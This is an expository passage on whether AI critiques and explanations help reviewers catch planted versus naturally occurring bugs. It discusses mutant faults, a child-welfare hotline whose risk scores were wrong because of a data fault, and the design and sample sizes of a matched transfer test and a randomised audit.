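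An explanation study compares two ways of working, so it matters whether methods rank in the same order on artificial faults as on real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), which compares ways of deciding which tests to run first, suggests they might not. Mutants, which are artificial faults, may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults, and this would favour some methods over others. The paper also mentions an experiment by Patterson and colleagues, who concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults in this kind of comparison.

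The method of planting also affects difficulty. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults were about as hard to detect as real ones, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder. Similarly, contractors working for McAleese and colleagues planted bugs that were harder than the natural ones. In both fields, though, the "real" faults are mostly ones that somebody found. Nobody knows how planted faults compare with real ones that are still undiscovered, which reviewers most need help finding.

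### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Software faults sometimes cause unplanted errors in ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the reports it flagged as most serious. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong information about some families, which made some scores wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores to see how people had reacted to the wrong ones while staff were unaware of the fault.

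Staff overrode the tool by declining to investigate 34% of all the reports it flagged and 43% of those it should not have flagged, even though an override took extra effort. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families investigated despite an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

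This is encouraging because it shows that experienced people in a real job can notice a tool's errors. But unlike many reviewers, they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were often correct even when the tool's information was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If a model has the right facts but reasons badly from them, the error will be harder to catch by checking the records.

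Staff saw a score without an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues could imagine a list of the facts behind each score revealing the fault, or looking so complete that staff stopped checking the records. An error in this study also means a score that differed from what the tool should have calculated, which isn't quite the same as a wrong prediction about a child.

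A company can study its own past accidents in the same way. If a tool malfunctioned for a month and only some reviewers had explanations, the company could use its records to compare how many errors each group caught. Unless it had assigned explanations at random, the groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is a useful supplement to an experiment but can't replace one.

### A direct test

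To test transfer, researchers need to measure how much an explanation helps people catch planted errors and natural ones in the same study, keeping everything else as similar as possible. For the software company, the test could work as follows.

1. **Collect natural bugs from ordinary work.** Experts should find them by checking randomly selected code, or an enriched sample with known weights. Bugs that reviewers or the critic found first would bring back verification bias. Bugs from standard programming exercises are a poor substitute, even if the model made them itself. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' errors on exercises with their errors in real projects. On the exercises, 72% of errors were failed checks of the program's result. In the projects, almost half came from asking for a part or function that an object did not have.

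2. **Plant a matching bug for each natural one.** The two should be of the same type and sit in programs of similar length and complexity. Engineers who don't know which bugs are natural can rate how much harm each would do. To match difficulty, a separate group of reviewers should look for the bugs without critiques, with several people judging each bug. If only one or two people judge a bug, luck will largely decide whether it seems hard. Researchers should not match the bugs on whether the critique mentions them, since that may be exactly how planted and natural bugs differ.

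3. **Assign reviewers at random to work with or without critiques.** Everyone should see planted bugs, natural bugs and correct code, some of it with harmless edits, in an order that gives no clue to which is which. The critic should receive all the code in the same form, and should not be one that the planters used to choose their bugs.

4. **Subtract the gain on natural bugs from the gain on planted bugs.** A result near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, means the gain carries over. The false-alarm rate comes from the correct code, so it is the same for both kinds of bug, and any difference must come from the catch rates.

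Matching planted and natural errors on difficulty also avoids the choice between catch rate and d′ as the measure of the gain. The same improvement in discrimination adds fewer points to a catch rate that starts at 10% than to one that starts at 27%, so the choice matters only when reviewers catch the two kinds of error at different rates without help.

The matched comparison shows whether it matters that someone planted the bug. But the bugs that were easy to match may not be typical, so to estimate the gain the company can expect, the researchers should also report the gain on the natural bugs, including any they could not match, weighted to reflect ordinary use.

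### A randomised audit in ordinary work

Even a matched study can differ from the job because people know they are in a study, bugs are more common, and nobody suffers if they miss one. The company should confirm the result by randomly assigning real code to be reviewed with or without critiques. If reviewers are likely to learn from the critiques, it should randomly assign reviewers rather than pieces of code. Experts should later check a random sample from each group without knowing which code had critiques.

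Experts need to check rejected code as well as accepted code, because missed bugs alone don't give a catch rate. By the formula for two proportions, detecting a fall in missed bugs from 73 to 55 per 10,000 pieces of code takes about 31,000 pieces per group. Comparing catch rates takes 10,800 pieces per group, because the catch rate allows for the possibility that one group receives more buggy code than the other.

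Even 10,800 is too many for most companies. An enriched sample reduces the number, but the rule for choosing what to check must be the same in both groups and must not depend on what reviewers decided. The company can also save expert time by counting bugs that appear later, such as those that cause crashes, though this count misses bugs that cause no visible trouble. A small audit can't confirm an 18-point gain, but it can show whether reviewers open the critiques, how much longer they take and whether they start rejecting far more code.

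### The cost of testing transfer

The comparison of gains involves four groups of judgements, or cells: planted and natural bugs, each with and without critiques. Suppose critiques raise the catch rate for planted bugs from 27% to 45%, and for natural bugs only from 27% to 36%, so the gain halves. By the formula for comparing gains at two prevalences, the number of judgements of wrong code needed in each cell, for 80% power, is

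n = 7.85 × (0.197 + 0.248 + 0.197 + 0.230) / 0.09² ≈ 845

The numbers in the first brackets are p(1 − p) for the four catch rates. The common variant of the formula gives 860, about eight times the 108 judgements per condition needed to detect the original 18-point gain. Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of judgements needed, and estimating four catch rates instead of two roughly doubles it again.

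With 845 judgements in each cell and equal numbers of wrong and correct pieces, reviewers would have to make 6,760 decisions. At 50 minutes each, that is about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. Detecting a complete failure to carry over, where critiques don't help reviewers catch natural bugs at all, would take only about 200 judgements per cell.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which would require 845 different natural bugs. Showing each bug to several reviewers reduces the number of bugs needed but increases the number of judgements. The next table shows how quickly the number of judgements grows. It assumes, as before, that critiques help only when they name the real bug. It also assumes that they name a third of the planted bugs and a sixth of the natural ones, and that reviewers are equally skilled.

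| Different bugs of each kind | Reviewers judging each bug, per condition | Judgements per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | 1 | 845 |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 150 | 16 | 2,400 |
| 100 | No number is enough | — |

At 1% prevalence, experts checking code at random would have to review about 30,000 pieces to find 300 natural bugs. The company in the running example has only about 100 bugs in its 10,000 pieces of code, so it could not run this test even with unlimited reviewers. Several companies could pool their natural bugs if they were willing to share them.

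In a smaller study with 108 independent judgements in each cell, the 95% range for the difference between the gains would extend about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. Even if the two measured gains were equal, the study could not rule out that the true gain on natural bugs was only half the gain on planted ones.

A company that only wants to know whether critiques help with its own bugs is better off skipping the comparison and testing critiques on natural bugs directly. Detecting a 9-point gain takes 415 judgements of natural bugs in each of two conditions, or 830 in all. The transfer test takes 1,690 judgements of natural bugs and another 1,690 of planted ones. The extra judgements are worthwhile mainly for researchers who expect to reuse the same method of planting bugs many times, because every later study could then rely on planted bugs, which are easier to get. They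 would have to repeat the test when the models change, since a new model may make different mistakes.
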